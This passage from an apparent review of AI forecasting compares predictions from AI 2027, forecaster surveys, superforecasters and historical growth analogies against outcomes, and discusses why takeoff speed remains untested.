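| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

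These forecasters made some of the same errors as AI 2027, overestimating SWE-bench scores and public concern, but they did much worse on revenue. AI 2027 was only about $2 billion too low for OpenAI, but it had the advantage of coming out in April, whereas the survey gave participants an outdated figure for OpenAI. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

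Only a few dozen people explained their reasoning. Most of the explanations Epoch AI describes were about trends, or about which tests companies would try hardest on. People whose Cybench forecasts were too low tended to say only that the test was hard, without extending its trend. The nearest thing to a base rate was the argument that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they reach the steep part of the curve. People applied this argument to SWE-bench, where the median forecast was too high. One failure doesn't discredit the argument, and Epoch AI thought the reasoning was broadly right and was puzzled that scores hadn't risen further.

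People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were slightly less accurate on the survey than those who expected them later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy on the 2025 forecasts therefore doesn't help much in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

Forecasters who wrote no scenario have often underestimated AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast in January how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March the figure already looked too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people do dangerous work in biology.

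Superforecasters have a reputation for using base rates, but their probabilities alone are not enough to establish that base rates caused their error. Someone who started from the record of AI at the Olympiad would have found no gold medals, while someone who started from chess, Go and poker would have found a series of human champions losing to machines. Christiano, who had relied on his intuition, gave 8% in his bet with Yudkowsky, almost the same as the experts. Many careful people underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but it is unclear from these cases whether a better choice of method would have made their forecasts more accurate.

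### Which analogies made a claim that time could test

Most historical comparisons haven't yet risked much.

| Comparison | Claim | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's population curve | Infinite population on 13 November 2026 | Not yet due, but already wrong because growth has slowed |
| Hanson's growth modes, counted in doublings | A new mode in 1976 or 1996 | Wrong before he published it; his later counts give dates from 2067 |
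| Roodman's accelerating economy | Infinite output, with a median date of 2047 | Not yet due, but recent growth is slower than the curve |
| Electricity | Productivity gains two to four decades after adoption | Not due before the 2040s |
| CeSIA's three technologies | Dangerous capabilities two to five years after safe ones | No agreed starting date |
| Apes and humans | An abrupt change at some point | No date or measure |
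| Failed prophecies | No new world | No date at which it would be confirmed |

Only von Foerster's curve and Hanson's first count have clearly failed, though the curve's date is still a few weeks away. Both forecast growth in general and used no evidence about AI. The electricity and industrial analogies both predict no productivity boom yet, so a year without a boom doesn't favor the electricity analogy.

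AI Impacts' count of technological jumps comes closest to a usable base rate, at about one large jump per thousand years of a trend. At that rate, someone who followed 40 AI trends for five years should expect only 0.2 jumps, so seeing none would be nearly uninformative.

Cotra's 2020 forecast came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but it assumed that software efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task that had become easy for AI. This was in effect the wrong reference class, because efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. *What 2026 looks like* also underestimated the improvement, with a tenfold gain in software efficiency between 2020 and 2025. If efficiency tripled every year, the real gain was more than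 200-fold. The story could still be right about chatbots because most of its predictions didn't depend on that number.

The planning fallacy might also have provided a forecast. The honours students in the 1994 experiment expected to take 34 days and took 55, so they worked at 0.62 of the pace they expected, which is close to the first grade given to AI 2027. But nobody applied the students' delay to AI 2027 in advance, and AI 2027 forecast other people's work rather than its writers' own, so the match is probably a coincidence.

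### Takeoff speed remains untested

All the graded results come from before the takeoff in AI 2027 begins. They concern benchmark scores, money, computing power and how much AI helps people, in years when people still did most of the research. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 is the more speculative of his scenarios because *What 2026 looks like* had to predict fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities and how society would react, whereas AI 2027 does that for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. He thinks it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the earlier scenario does now.

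The pace multiplier doesn't capture this difference because it stretches the whole scenario by the same factor. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a takeoff that lasts a year in AI 2027 would last about 18 months. But how long a takeoff lasts depends on how strong the feedback loop is, and a year of slow benchmark progress is only indirect evidence about that. AI could automate coding later than in the scenario and then accelerate faster, or automate it on time and then stall.

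The team's forecasts of takeoff speed have changed in 2026 mainly because they changed their model. The changes may all be improvements, but none was based on observing a takeoff. The team forecast a somewhat slower takeoff after allowing for the time needed to retrain an AI with each improved algorithm. An unpublished test of research taste, from a group called P-Zero Research, led Lifland to expect AI's judgement to improve faster. Brendan Halstead, who joined the other two as a forecaster in August, allowed for unforeseen delays. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts.

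METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is the closest thing to direct evidence, but it is consistent with both a feedback loop that levels off and one that doesn't. For the same reason, *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, still lists his predicted intelligence explosion of 2027 to 2029 as "pending". The AI 2027 team thought in February that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

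If a takeoff begins, it will provide only one observation. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year and Lifland's was about two, so an 18-month takeoff would surprise neither of them.
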